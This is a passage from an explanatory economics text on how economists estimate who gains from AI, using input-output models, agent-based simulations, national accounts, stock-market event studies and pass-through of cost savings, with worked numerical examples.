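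Estimates for the United States suggest somewhat more flexibility. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) estimated elasticities for 174 industries. They averaged 0.49, and 86% were below one, which supports the view that most inputs are complements. The average doesn't settle who gains, because in the two-industry economy, software workers who can't move break even at almost exactly that value. They lose 2.5% at 0.4 and gain 1.7% at 0.6. About 14% of the estimates were zero or negative. A negative elasticity would mean that firms switch toward an input when it gets more expensive, so the individual figures are probably noisy.

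Filippucci and colleagues report that their main results are "broadly robust to different choices of elasticities". In their central scenario, every country adopts some AI, so relative prices and trade patterns don't shift much. They accept that elasticities can affect the size of the effects when one country doesn't adopt AI, but not the overall conclusion. This is a fair defense of the national totals, which depend little on substitution when changes are small, but a weaker defense of estimates of who gains and loses within a country. In the two-industry economy, the total was 5% at every elasticity, while the software workers' result ranged from +7.5% to −10%.

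### Old tables and fixed links

The OECD study estimates gains up to 2034 with an input-output table for 2019, the latest global table available at the time. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge this and expect errors in both directions. Trade in digital services has probably grown since 2019, which would make their estimates of gains through trade too low, but recent trade disruptions may have weakened other links.

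Liu and Lin (2026), in *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks*, measured how quickly tables of who supplies whom within a country go out of date. They compared the supply pattern across years, after removing changes that only reflect industries growing or shrinking. In 25 countries with annual national tables, a table put 6.6% of the pattern in the wrong place after one year, 14.7% after five years and 21.2% after ten. After around fifteen years, the gap between 2019 and 2034, a country's own table was about as inaccurate as a generic template based on other countries.

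Using the 2019 table seems sensible, because a newer one would not necessarily be better. Liu and Lin found that the OECD had national tables for 52 of 80 economies in 2019 but only 20 in 2022, and filled many of the gaps with average patterns from elsewhere. In the 2022 table for the United States, the construction industry buys 15% of its domestic inputs from itself, up from less than 0.1% in every year from 1997 to 2021. The results for particular industries still deserve less confidence than those for whole countries.

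Fixed supply links are a related problem. In the OECD model, a firm can buy more from a supplier that gets cheaper, but an industry that bought nothing from a foreign supplier in 2019 never starts to. Purchases in these models do respond to prices, but price responses explain only part of how supply chains change. By Liu and Lin's measure, which leaves out changes that a standard model would attribute to prices, a fifth of the pattern of purchases still shifts within ten years. AI could speed up that shift by letting firms do work themselves that they used to buy, or buy services that didn't exist in 2019.

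New supplier links may not change the national total much at first. A firm that is only just willing to switch suppliers saves almost nothing by switching, for the same reason that moving a worker between industries adds almost nothing in an efficient economy. But the old supplier can lose a large part of its sales, and an industry-level table doesn't show that loss if the new supplier is in the same industry and country. Tracing the loss requires data on individual firms and a model in which firms take time to find new customers.

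## Simulating an economy that is out of equilibrium

Equilibrium models skip over the adjustment to AI, which can take a decade or more. In the meantime, people lose jobs, find others, and earn more or less than they eventually will. Some economists therefore simulate the adjustment. They argue that firms and workers respond slowly and by rules of thumb, so who gains depends on how the economy adjusts as well as where it ends up.

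In the two-industry economy, who gains can change a lot on the way to equilibrium. With a 10% productivity gain in software and an elasticity of 0.5, services workers got the whole gain when nobody could change industry, but everyone gained 5% once about 2.5% of software workers had left.

Now suppose they leave gradually. After the first year, 1% of software workers leave because services pay 10% more, and fewer leave each year as the gap narrows. In a slower version, only a quarter as many leave for the same gap. To first order, the gains compared with no AI are:

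| | Software workers | Services workers | Software workers, slower moves | Services workers, slower moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0% | +10% | 0% | +10% |
| Year 2 | +2% | +8% | +0.5% | +9.5% |
| Year 5 | +4.4% | +5.6% | +1.7% | +8.3% |
| Year 10 | +4.9% | +5.1% | +3.1% | +6.9% |
| Ten-year total, as a share of one year's pay | 38% | 62% | 17% | 83% |

Both versions lead to the same equilibrium, but over ten years software workers gain more than twice as much when people move faster.

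### Rules of thumb and complex systems

In an *agent-based model*, researchers give each simulated firm, household or bank (an agent) a rule for making decisions, and a computer applies the rules repeatedly. J. Doyne Farmer (2025) gives an example in *Quantitative agent-based models* of a house seller who asks about 5% more than similar houses have sold for, waits a month or so, and cuts the price by about 10% if the house hasn't sold. Standard models instead assume that people make the best choice available to them. Farmer argues that people rarely can in complicated situations, and that a simulation can include more realistic detail because researchers don't have to calculate those best choices.

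Farmer belongs to a group often called complexity economists, who treat the economy as a *complex system*. The term refers to specific kinds of behavior, which the accounting market from the start can illustrate:

- **Feedback:** the effects of a change act back on its cause. Accountants who lose work spend less at the bakery, which then buys less accounting.
- **Thresholds:** a small change can have a large effect at a particular point. A firm whose costs are $900 per client survives a fee cut from $950 to $910, but a further cut to $890 may close it.
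- **Dependence on the path:** if the fee later returns to $950, the closed firm does not reopen, and its clients have gone elsewhere.

A complex system need not have many parts. Farmer describes a model of financial markets with one bank, one investment fund and one asset. The bank borrows more when prices have recently been calm. While the bank is small, the price settles down. Once the bank passes a certain size, the market jumps to large booms and crashes, even without outside shocks. These crashes follow from fixed rules, so a complex system need not be random. It can also reach equilibrium, as this model does when the bank is small. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008) similarly argued in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* that equilibrium models make useful predictions in some situations but not in others.

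### A simulated digital boom

Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, simulated the world economy with 163 industries in each of 49 countries or regions. A single firm represents each industry in each country. Every country also has low-, medium- and high-skill workers and a group of capital owners, which makes 8,183 agents in total. The simulation starts from an equilibrium that matches input-output data for 2022, and each year has 20 steps. In each step:

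- Firms and households divide their spending among their suppliers.
- Sellers move their prices halfway to the level that would match demand to supply. If they run short, every buyer gets the same fraction of its order.
- Buyers move their spending halfway to the best mix at the new prices.
- Some workers move to better-paid industries in their own country. They can only move directly between industries that buy similar inputs, which is a stand-in for needing similar skills.

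Prices adjust quickly under these rules, and only about 6% of a gap remains after ten weeks. Workers adjust much more slowly. In the main version, each step moves at most 1.5% of the working hours that would have to move to equalize pay.

The study models a productivity gain in digital industries rather than AI adoption. Six industries, including computer services, telecommunications, and makers of electrical machinery and watches, become 35% more productive over ten years. The 35% is an assumption, not an estimate of what AI will do. Productivity elsewhere stays the same, and the simulation runs for another five years. An accounting firm in the model can therefore gain from buying cheaper software, but its accountants don't become more productive by using it.

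Dueñas and Mandel compare two assumptions about how digital inputs enter production. With *low embeddedness*, every industry treats digital inputs as a separate group of purchases that can't easily replace labor and capital (an elasticity of substitution of 0.33). With *high embeddedness*, 49 industries more exposed to digital technology or AI can make this replacement more easily (0.8). If digital inputs get 10% cheaper relative to labor, a bank would use about 3% more of them per worker with low embeddedness and about 8% more with high embeddedness.

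In the European Union, *gross output*, the total sales of all firms after adjusting for prices, ends up about 4% higher with low embeddedness and 5% higher with high embeddedness. GDP rises by about 3% in both cases. Gross output increases most in China and Korea, by about 11% with high embeddedness, while China's GDP rises by nearly 6%.

Gross output rises more than GDP because, like the sum of the sales shares, it double-counts what firms sell to each other. Suppose a shop replaces a $10 in-house bookkeeping job with $10 of software, which the software firm makes using only labor. The shop's value added falls by $10 and the software firm's rises by $10, so GDP is unchanged, but gross output rises by the software firm's $10 of sales. Treating the rise in gross output as the gain from technology would therefore overstate that gain.

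The assumption about embeddedness affects gross output far more than GDP. In the most responsive case that Dueñas and Mandel tested, with a 40% productivity gain and an elasticity of 1.25, high embeddedness makes world gross output rise by about 9.1% instead of 5.5%, and GDP by about 4.5% instead of 3.9%. This fits the earlier finding that substitution matters less for the national total than for how industries and workers share it.

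Value added falls in some industries even as GDP rises. With high embeddedness, it grows in digital industries by between 48% (in Britain) and just over 70% (in China), but in farming and food it falls in Mexico, India and Canada. Workers' total pay in digital industries rises by roughly 5% to 14% before adjusting for prices, partly because more people work there. Total pay falls in most other industries, but those workers aren't necessarily worse off, because consumer prices fall too.

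The simulation can't produce unemployment, because the total hours worked in each country never change. Dueñas and Mandel instead measure how unevenly industries pay people with the same skills:

labor gap = hours worked in an industry × (1 − industry's wage / average wage)

An industry with 1,000 workers who earn 5% less than average has a gap of 50 workers. In Germany, such gaps add up to 1.0–1.3% of employment if nobody can change industry, and to 0.5–0.6% even if people move very quickly. In the United States, they fall from 0.5–0.7% to almost zero if people move very quickly. The study treats the gaps as a sign of who might lose their jobs if their industry shrank.

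Dueñas and Mandel focus on the end of the simulation, even though the main argument for simulating is that the path matters. In the main version, results settle about a year after productivity stops rising. An equilibrium model with the same elasticities and limits on moving might therefore give similar totals for output and GDP. The labor gaps are more distinctive, since they show where, 15 years after productivity began to rise, people would still gain by moving.

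### Which jobs people can reach

Similar inputs are only a rough guide to where someone can work. A hospital's accountant could more easily join a car factory's accounts department than become a nurse. In *Occupational mobility and automation*, Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021) instead used records of how Americans changed jobs between 2010 and 2017. They built an *occupational-mobility network*, which links 464 occupations by how often people move from one to another.

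In their simulation, each unemployed person applies for one job at a time:

chance of applying to an occupation ∝ its vacancies × how often people make that move

Suppose a laid-off dispatcher can reach only two occupations. One has 100 vacancies and attracts 2% of dispatchers who change occupation. The other has 20 vacancies and attracts 10%. The dispatcher is equally likely to apply to either, because 100 × 2% = 20 × 10%. Each vacancy then goes to a randomly chosen applicant, and vacancies without applicants stay open. One part of the network can therefore have more applicants than vacancies while jobs in another stay unfilled.

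Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues then simulated automation over 30 years, with most of the change occurring in about ten of those years. They took each occupation's risk of automation from a study by Frey and Osborne and kept employers' total demand for workers constant. Unemployment still rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. When they let people move equally easily between any two occupations, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%.

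A person's prospects can differ greatly from what their job's exposure suggests. In the simulation, dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had an automation risk of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 21% among dispatchers and fell by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who could move fairly easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers had a risk below 0.2, yet their long-term unemployment rose because people who had lost other jobs competed for theirs. Like food preparation workers, they would make a misleading comparison group.

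Limits on moving were also more likely to hurt low-wage occupations, but this result depends on which jobs technology replaces. With another set of scores, in which most occupations were similarly affected, total unemployment hardly changed and the limits had no significant relationship with wages.

The model reproduces a real example of path dependence. For the same number of vacancies, US unemployment has nearly always been higher during a recovery than during the preceding recession. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose some of the model's parameters to match this pattern between 2008 and 2018, and they acknowledge that they may have fitted the model to it too closely. Choosing the parameters by a different method changed the unemployment figures but not the overall findings.

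The numbers are not a forecast for today's AI. Frey and Osborne's scores predate the current tools and measure whether automation is technically possible, but the simulation treats them as the share of jobs that disappear. The simulation also leaves out wages and geography. If childcare pay fell as more people applied, some applicants would go elsewhere, and parents might hire more help. The simulation is still useful because it shows that two people with the same exposure to AI can have very different prospects, depending on which jobs they could move into.

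### What industry averages hide

Firms in the same industry also differ in ways that affect who gains. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) used data on 243,399 Hungarian firms and the 1.1 million supply links between them. On average, two firms in the same industry made only about a fifth of their purchases from the same industries, and a similar share of their sales to the same industries.

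They illustrate the problem using the example of an industry with two firms, one selling only to industry A and the other only to industry B. If a supplier to the first firm fails, A loses 25% of its output and B loses nothing. If a supplier to the second fails, B loses 33% and A loses nothing. An input-output table averages the two firms, so it gives the same estimate for either failure, a loss of 12.5% in A and 16.7% in B. Similarly, if only the accounting firm that serves bakeries gets better AI software, an industry average would attribute part of the saving to builders.

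To measure the error, Diem and colleagues simulated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using the fall in each firm's employment between January and May 2020. The firm-level network gave a loss of 11.5% of output, compared with 9.6% from the industry averages. They then ran 1,000 simulations that varied which firms in each industry were hit but kept each industry's total shock the same. Firm-level losses ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%, while the industry model gave 9.6% every time, missing up to 37% of the loss. For individual industries, its average error ranged from 60% too low to 150% too high.

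These errors in estimates for the whole economy would probably be smaller for AI gains. A firm that lacks an essential part may have to stop production, but one whose accounting gets cheaper just saves money. When Diem and colleagues assumed that other inputs could make up for a missing one, the national loss varied only from 9.5% to 10.8%, though the results for several industries still varied widely. Industry averages may therefore give a reasonable estimate of the total national gain from AI but a poor estimate of each industry's share. Diem and colleagues expect similar errors in estimates of growth, but they tested only losses.

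Few countries have data this detailed. Even the Hungarian data lack firms' imports and exports and assign each firm one product. Dueñas and Mandel's simulation has one firm per industry in each country, so it can't show a gain moving from one accounting firm to another in the same country.

### The problem of too many parameters

Critics object that a model with enough adjustable rules can reproduce almost any history without explaining it. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) calls this the "wilderness of high dimensional spaces", paraphrasing the economist Christopher Sims. In the example of software workers who move gradually, changing one number cut their ten-year gain from 38% to 17% of a year's pay. A simulation with dozens of such numbers could support many conclusions about who gains.

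The main alternative to agent-based models has this problem too, though that doesn't make agent-based models any more reliable. Central banks often forecast with *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which follow an economy over time as it responds to random shocks. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* points out that full versions of these models also have dozens of parameters.

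A better reply is to test the models on data that nobody used to build them. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) describes a simulation of Austria, by Poledna and colleagues, with one agent for every real person and firm. Its out-of-sample forecasts were competitive with those of both DSGE and statistical models. Matching DSGE models is not a very high bar, however, because according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026), they have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks when forecasting more than a quarter ahead.

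Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended the Austrian model to 38 countries. They used past data to estimate the seven most important parameters, all of which concern how firms set production and prices. In 33 countries, their three-year forecasts of GDP, inflation, consumption and investment had smaller errors than both the earlier agent-based model and a simple formula that predicts each figure from its previous value. This is good evidence that researchers can use data to constrain such models. But Wiese and colleagues didn't compare their model with an equilibrium model, and Farmer, one of the approach's main advocates, is a co-author.

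Researchers are also finding better ways to choose parameters. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate parameters for the occupational-mobility model. Dueñas and Mandel took a simpler approach and varied two assumptions: the size of the productivity gain and how easily digital inputs replace labor and capital. World GDP rose in every case, so the direction of their result is stable within the model, but they report no test of the model against past data.

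### A fair test

A model can forecast GDP well and still be wrong about who gains. A fairer test would use an earlier technology, such as office computers. An agent-based model and an equilibrium model would get the same data from before the technology spread and the same estimates of how much it raised each industry's productivity. Both would then predict prices, pay and employment by industry and occupation for each of the following years.

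Researchers would need to set each model's parameters using other periods or countries, so that models with more parameters had no built-in advantage. They should also include a simple benchmark, such as every industry continuing its previous trend, and use countries and years with genuine input-output data. Liu and Lin found that when a country had no national table for a year, the OECD's version was close to a shared template 88% of the time. A model could therefore look accurate across many countries partly because their tables were nearly the same.

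Even then, the simulation might do better because of its more detailed data, not because of its slow adjustment. Researchers could separate these explanations with Dueñas and Mandel's model, which converges to an equilibrium if prices adjust quickly. They could run it once with slow adjustment and once with fast adjustment, keeping everything else the same. If the slow version predicted past changes in pay and jobs more accurately, that would be much stronger evidence that who gains depends on the path the economy takes.

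## Reading gains from national accounts and share prices

Some economists prefer to measure income people have already received rather than predict it. Every dollar of value added goes to someone as wages or profit, so a gain that raises anyone's income should eventually appear in the national accounts, a country's official record of its production and income. This method doesn't require a control group or an elasticity estimated from another event, such as an earthquake. For income that hasn't arrived yet, these economists look at share prices, because investors lose money when they misjudge a company's future profits.

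### AI as capital

The accounts have no line for AI, so economists first have to decide where it belongs. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat it as a type of capital that combines software, data and computing power. One industry makes this capital, and the others use it alongside workers and ordinary equipment. Two signals should then show how far AI has spread among its users:

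- **AI capital's income share** is the part of an industry's value added that AI earns for its owners.
- **The rental price of AI** is what a firm pays to use one unit of AI capital for a year, after allowing for changes in quality.

If firms keep their costs as low as possible, one equation links the two:

AI capital's income / wages = constant × (wage / rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. Suppose AI earns $5 for every $100 of wages, and then its rental price halves while wages stay the same:

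| Elasticity (σ) | AI used per worker | AI's income per $100 of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | $3.50 |
| 1 | +100% | $5 |
| 2 | +300% | $10 |

In the first row, firms use 41% more AI but pay half as much for each unit, so AI's income falls. A small income share can therefore mean either that hardly anyone uses AI or that its use is widespread and it has become very cheap, and economists need to know the price to tell which.

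The price of AI is hard to measure because the models keep improving. Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and found that the price per token had a downward trend of 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, the decline was 38.5% a year. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error around this second estimate runs from 14% to 56%.

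The adjustment also relies on an arbitrary scale. A model that scores 150 counts as 15% more output than one that scores 130. If every score were 50 points lower, the same two models would differ by 25%, and the estimated price would fall at a different rate.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, got a much faster price decline. They estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. These figures imply that the price of a unit of AI fell by almost 90% a year (2.4 / 21 = 0.11). Their quality adjustment is based partly on the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which falls very quickly once that level is no longer the best available. The price has therefore fallen much less for firms that always buy the newest model than for firms satisfied with last year's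 performance.

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated elasticities, using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019. The elasticities between information technology and labor were all below one, as in the first row of the table. If that also holds for AI, cheaper AI would reduce the share of income that goes to its owners. But the data predate generative AI, and AI may be able to replace people in work that older software couldn't do.

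### Owned and rented AI

In the United States, the share of income going to software and other digital capital has risen since 2017, mostly within the software-producing industries. Part of this pattern comes from how firms pay for AI, which Bontadini and colleagues call the cloud boundary problem, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the economy has gained little from AI.

Suppose an accounting firm has sales of $1,000 and uses AI that costs $50 a year, including wear and a normal return for whoever owns it. The firm can buy the equipment and software itself, or rent the same AI from a cloud provider:

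| | Firm owns the AI | Firm rents the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Purchases from other firms | $200 | $250 |
| Firm's value added | $800 | $750 |
| – Wages | $600 | $600 |
| – Income from AI capital | $50 | $0 |
| – Other capital income | $150 | $150 |
| Cloud provider's capital income | $0 | $50 |
| Total value added | $800 | $800 |

The accountants do the same work with the same AI in both columns. But when the firm rents, its value added per worker is 6% lower, and its AI income is zero. Someone comparing industries might conclude that accounting firms use no AI and have become less productive.

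The second column correctly shows that the provider receives $50 of income, but most or all of that pays for equipment, so the $50 doesn't measure the provider's gain. If the provider could charge $80 for the same service, the extra $30 would be a gain from market power. The accounts would record the whole $80 as capital income, and nobody could separate the $30 from the rest without knowing the provider's costs.

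International rules agreed in 2025 solve only part of the problem. They count a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's own investment if the user bears the risk of operating it. But most firms pay for AI by subscription or by use, which the rules still treat as an ordinary purchase. When Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back to the industries that paid them, digital capital's income share outside the software industry rose appreciably. This adjustment shows that the official figures understate the spread of digital capital. It doesn't measure how much they understate the spread of AI, because it also includes ordinary cloud storage and computing.

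### Unrecorded investment and the J-curve

Firms also make investments that hardly appear in the accounts. To get much out of AI, a firm may have to redesign jobs, clean up its data and retrain people. Statisticians treat most of this as a running cost, even though the benefits can last for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the result as a *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity first drops below true productivity and later rises above it.

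For example, take a firm whose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, 10 of them stop serving clients and reorganize the firm around AI:

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onward | 110 | 0 | 110 | 106 |

In the first two years, the firm is as productive as before, but a tenth of its output is reorganization, which nobody counts. From year 3, the recorded gain of 10% is too large, because the firm is also using the 20 units of reorganization it produced earlier. If those units are equivalent to 4 extra workers, true productivity is 110 / 104, a gain of about 6%.

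Some evidence fits the first part of the curve. Companies that were piloting AI had lower profit margins than those with little or no AI, and the executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed. But poor results today are just as consistent with wasted spending on AI as with large gains later. A better test would be to record what firms spend on reorganization and check whether the biggest spenders later outperform the rest.

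US labor productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The early part of a J-curve can't explain this speedup, because productivity dips there. The later part could, but only if a large wave of reorganization came before most firms had generative AI.

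CSIS attributes the increase to firms that kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since worked off the surplus. Output grew about as fast as before 2020, while growth in labor input slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours, but none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up. The industry data end in 2024, and AI may have started to affect productivity since then. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who studied AI's effect on chip prices, also conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has so far been small.

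### Who has been paid so far

The income that AI has clearly generated belongs to its suppliers. Bontadini and colleagues estimate worldwide revenue in 2025 for each part of the industry:

| What the sellers provide | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants | $19 billion |
| Access to models for developers and businesses | $20 billion |
| Tools for building and running AI systems | $6 billion |
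| AI services from cloud providers | $27 billion |
| AI chips | $180 billion |

Chip sellers took in two and a half times as much revenue as all sellers of AI software and services combined. Revenue is a poor guide to profit, and much of the chip revenue came from companies buying capacity for customers they don't have yet. Carollo and colleagues found that companies that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes what those companies pay to cloud providers, so their share of the industry's value added may be much smaller.

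More money is on its way to suppliers. Carollo and colleagues found that firms announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new US data centers in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to a Chinese news summary of their paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). The demand has raised the prices of memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards, and consumers are starting to pay more too. Prices in a category that includes computers, video equipment and software rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year in the previous three years. Some software companies may also be passing on the cost of their new AI features.

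Recorded profits make price spillovers look like gains from AI. If the price of the memory in a laptop rises from $60 to $100 while the cost of making it stays the same, a total of AI suppliers' profits would include the extra $40 as a gain but leave out the $40 that the laptop maker or its customers lost.

The AI boom can also cause losses through interest rates, even for people who don't buy AI or memory chips. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), spending on data centers pushes rates up, though weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. People who delay building a house because borrowing costs more can lose from the boom.

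### Chips from abroad

Much of the money that Americans spend on data centers becomes income in other countries. GDP covers only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If a cloud company spends $100 million on a data center, including $75 million on imported servers and chips, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so US GDP rises by $25 million. The other $75 million goes to workers and owners abroad, except for whatever returns to US companies that designed the chips.

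*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) assumed that imports made up 75% of the recent increase in data-center spending, based on import shares of roughly 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. The split is uncertain, since Carollo and colleagues put the imported share of data-center spending at about half, as 金融界 reported. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, Furman estimated that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, even though the spending equaled 1.3% of GDP. This estimate covers demand from the building boom but not any productivity gain from using AI.

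Quarterly figures show a similar pattern. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted. In *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (2026), di Giovanni noted that the overall US trade balance has barely changed despite the jump in imports of chips and servers. Furman found that the rest of the trade deficit had shrunk as the AI part grew. A country's total trade balance is therefore a poor guide to how much AI income goes abroad.

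### Event studies

Share prices can change within minutes of some news, and an *event study* uses that change to estimate how much the news is worth to a company's owners. Researchers first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Suppose a retailer's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day an AI company releases a new model, the market rises by 1% and the retailer's shares rise by 4%. The market's rise accounts for 1.2% of that, so the abnormal return is 4% − 1.2% = 2.8%. If the retailer was worth $50 billion before the release, investors think the new model will bring the retailer's shareholders an extra $1.4 billion in present value.

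In an event study of ChatGPT's release, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang found that shares of companies whose workers' tasks were more exposed to generative AI rose by about 5% relative to those of less exposed companies (cited in Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*).

Event studies also have a missing intercept. If a new model makes every company more valuable, the market return rises, and the formula subtracts that common gain from each company's result. Event studies also measure only the effects investors did not expect. If investors already expected an excellent model, prices may not move when it is released, and may fall if it is only good.

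### Winners and losers in the stock market

Borri and colleagues extended the idea from single events to every week between early 2024 and early 2026. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. From the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users, they built a single index of growth in AI use, which they call the AI factor. For each US company, they then estimated:

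weekly return = a + b × AI factor + c × market return + error

The coefficient b, called the *AI beta*, shows whether a company's shares do better or worse than usual when AI use grows quickly. Retail companies had the highest average beta, while health companies and makers of non-durable goods such as food and cosmetics had negative averages. High-tech companies averaged close to zero. Among large companies, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, ranked highest and the vaccine maker Moderna ranked lowest. The chip designer AMD was also near the bottom.

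These scores don't establish who gains from AI. A retailer's shares may rise in the same weeks as AI use for unrelated reasons, such as the time of year. AMD's low score doesn't mean that AI has hurt AMD, because the equation already accounts for the market return, which the AI boom has pushed up, and b captures only what is left. Each estimate fits three coefficients to just 13 weeks of data, so individual companies' betas are very noisy, although averaging them over two years helps.

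The betas contain some information about later returns. Each week, Borri and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by AI beta. Over the following week, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 0.6 percentage points on average. The gap was wider around a set of 29 releases by leading AI developers, reaching 1.7 percentage points within five trading days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced that gap to 0.9 points, which was only weakly significant.

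Investors may have kept learning that AI would help these companies more than they had thought, in which case the higher returns reflect expected gains. Or the returns may compensate for risk, because investors who consider the shares risky hold them only if they earn more on average. Borri and colleagues consider both explanations possible. The gap is still 0.34 points a week when they leave out weeks with major releases, so surprise about new models can't fully explain it.

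They also used the companies' betas to rank occupations. Work that involves a lot of communication scored higher, and analytical work scored lower. Standard measures of AI exposure explained less than 2% of the differences in these scores between occupations, so the two kinds of score measure different things. A high beta-based score only means that people in the occupation tend to work in industries whose shares rise with AI use, so shareholders could gain while the workers' pay stays the same.

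### The sell-off of fall 2026

Technology shares fell sharply in the fall of 2026. Writing about one such drop, CSIS said investors seemed to be reconsidering prices that relied on optimistic expectations of AI. In early November, Furman noted that analysts had kept raising their forecasts for data-center spending, but said recent events might change this. Chip makers' future profits depend on this spending, and some local governments have restricted data centers because of the power and water they use, as 金融界 reported.

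Share prices can fall a long way without AI becoming any less useful. A standard formula for a company whose profits grow steadily, and which pays them out to its owners, shows how this can happen even if current profits don't change:

share price = next year's profit per share / (return investors require − growth in profit)

Suppose a chip maker expects to earn $6 per share next year, and investors require a return of 8% and expect profits to grow by 5% a year. The share is worth $6 / (0.08 − 0.05) = $200. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4% but still expect $6 next year, the share is worth $6 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $150, a quarter less. It also falls to $150 if only the required return changes, rising to 9% because the company seems riskier.

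The earlier rise in share prices still had real effects. A shareholder who sold before the sell-off kept the money, and whoever bought the shares took the loss. Higher share prices also made people feel richer and spend more. Furman estimates that the stock boom and the data-center boom together had raised GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of data centers alone. Just seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies after ChatGPT's release.

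Even perfectly accurate share prices would leave out the gains of most people in the accounting example. When scarce accountants bargained for higher pay, they gained $70 per client, which no share price includes. Share prices also leave out most accounting firms, because their shares aren't publicly traded.

Share prices also leave out customers' gains, so a sell-off is hard to interpret. Suppose investors learn that the software vendor will soon face competition and have to cut its price from $110 per client to $20. Its shares fall sharply because it will lose $90 of profit per client. But the accounting firms' costs fall by $90 per client, and competition makes them cut their fees by the same amount, so their clients gain exactly what the vendor loses.

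## Do sellers or customers keep the gain?

Share prices reflect how much of the gain investors expect sellers to keep, and economists disagree about how much that will be. Those who study earlier technologies or survey AI users mostly conclude that customers get nearly all of it. Economists who study market power reply that customers gained so much in the past because sellers competed, and that AI companies may face less competition. Both arguments depend on pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price.

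### Pass-through with and without competition

Suppose each extra client costs an accounting firm the same amount, c. If many firms compete, the fee equals c (counting a normal profit as a cost), so when c falls by $1, the fee also falls by $1, which is a pass-through of 100%.

Now suppose one accounting firm serves a whole town. Nobody there would pay more than $1,100 for a year's accounts, and every $1 off the fee brings in one more client, which economists call linear demand. At a fee of p, the firm has 1,100 − p clients and earns p − c on each. Raising the fee by $1 earns an extra $1 from every client but drives one away. The best fee is where these two effects balance:

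1,100 − p = p − c

p = (1,100 + c) / 2

A $1 fall in c therefore lowers the fee by 50 cents. If AI cuts the cost per client from $900 to $800, the fee falls from $1,000 to $950 and the number of clients rises from 100 to 150.

Clients get a third of the total gain, even though the pass-through is one half. Their consumer surplus rises by $6,250, while the firm's profit rises by $12,500, from $10,000 to $22,500.

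The share of a saving that reaches customers differs in other kinds of market. If two firms serve the town and each decides how many clients to take on, they pass on two-thirds of a saving that both make. Four firms would pass on four-fifths. A monopolist whose demand leads it to charge a fixed 50% above cost would cut its price by $1.50 for every $1 saved. Researchers therefore can't infer pass-through from market power alone and have to measure it.

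### A chain of two sellers

Many gains from AI pass through two sellers, the AI vendor and the firm that uses its software. Suppose the vendor and an accounting firm that buys its software are both monopolists facing linear demand. The vendor passes on half of any fall in its costs to the firm, and the firm passes on half of that price cut to its clients. Clients therefore receive a quarter of the vendor's cost saving.

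In the next table, cheaper computing cuts the vendor's cost by $8 per client:

| Software vendor | Accounting firms | Fall in software price | Fall in fee | Clients' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Competitive | $8 | $8 | All |
| Monopoly | Competitive | $4 | $4 | A third |
| Competitive | Monopoly | $8 | $4 | A third |
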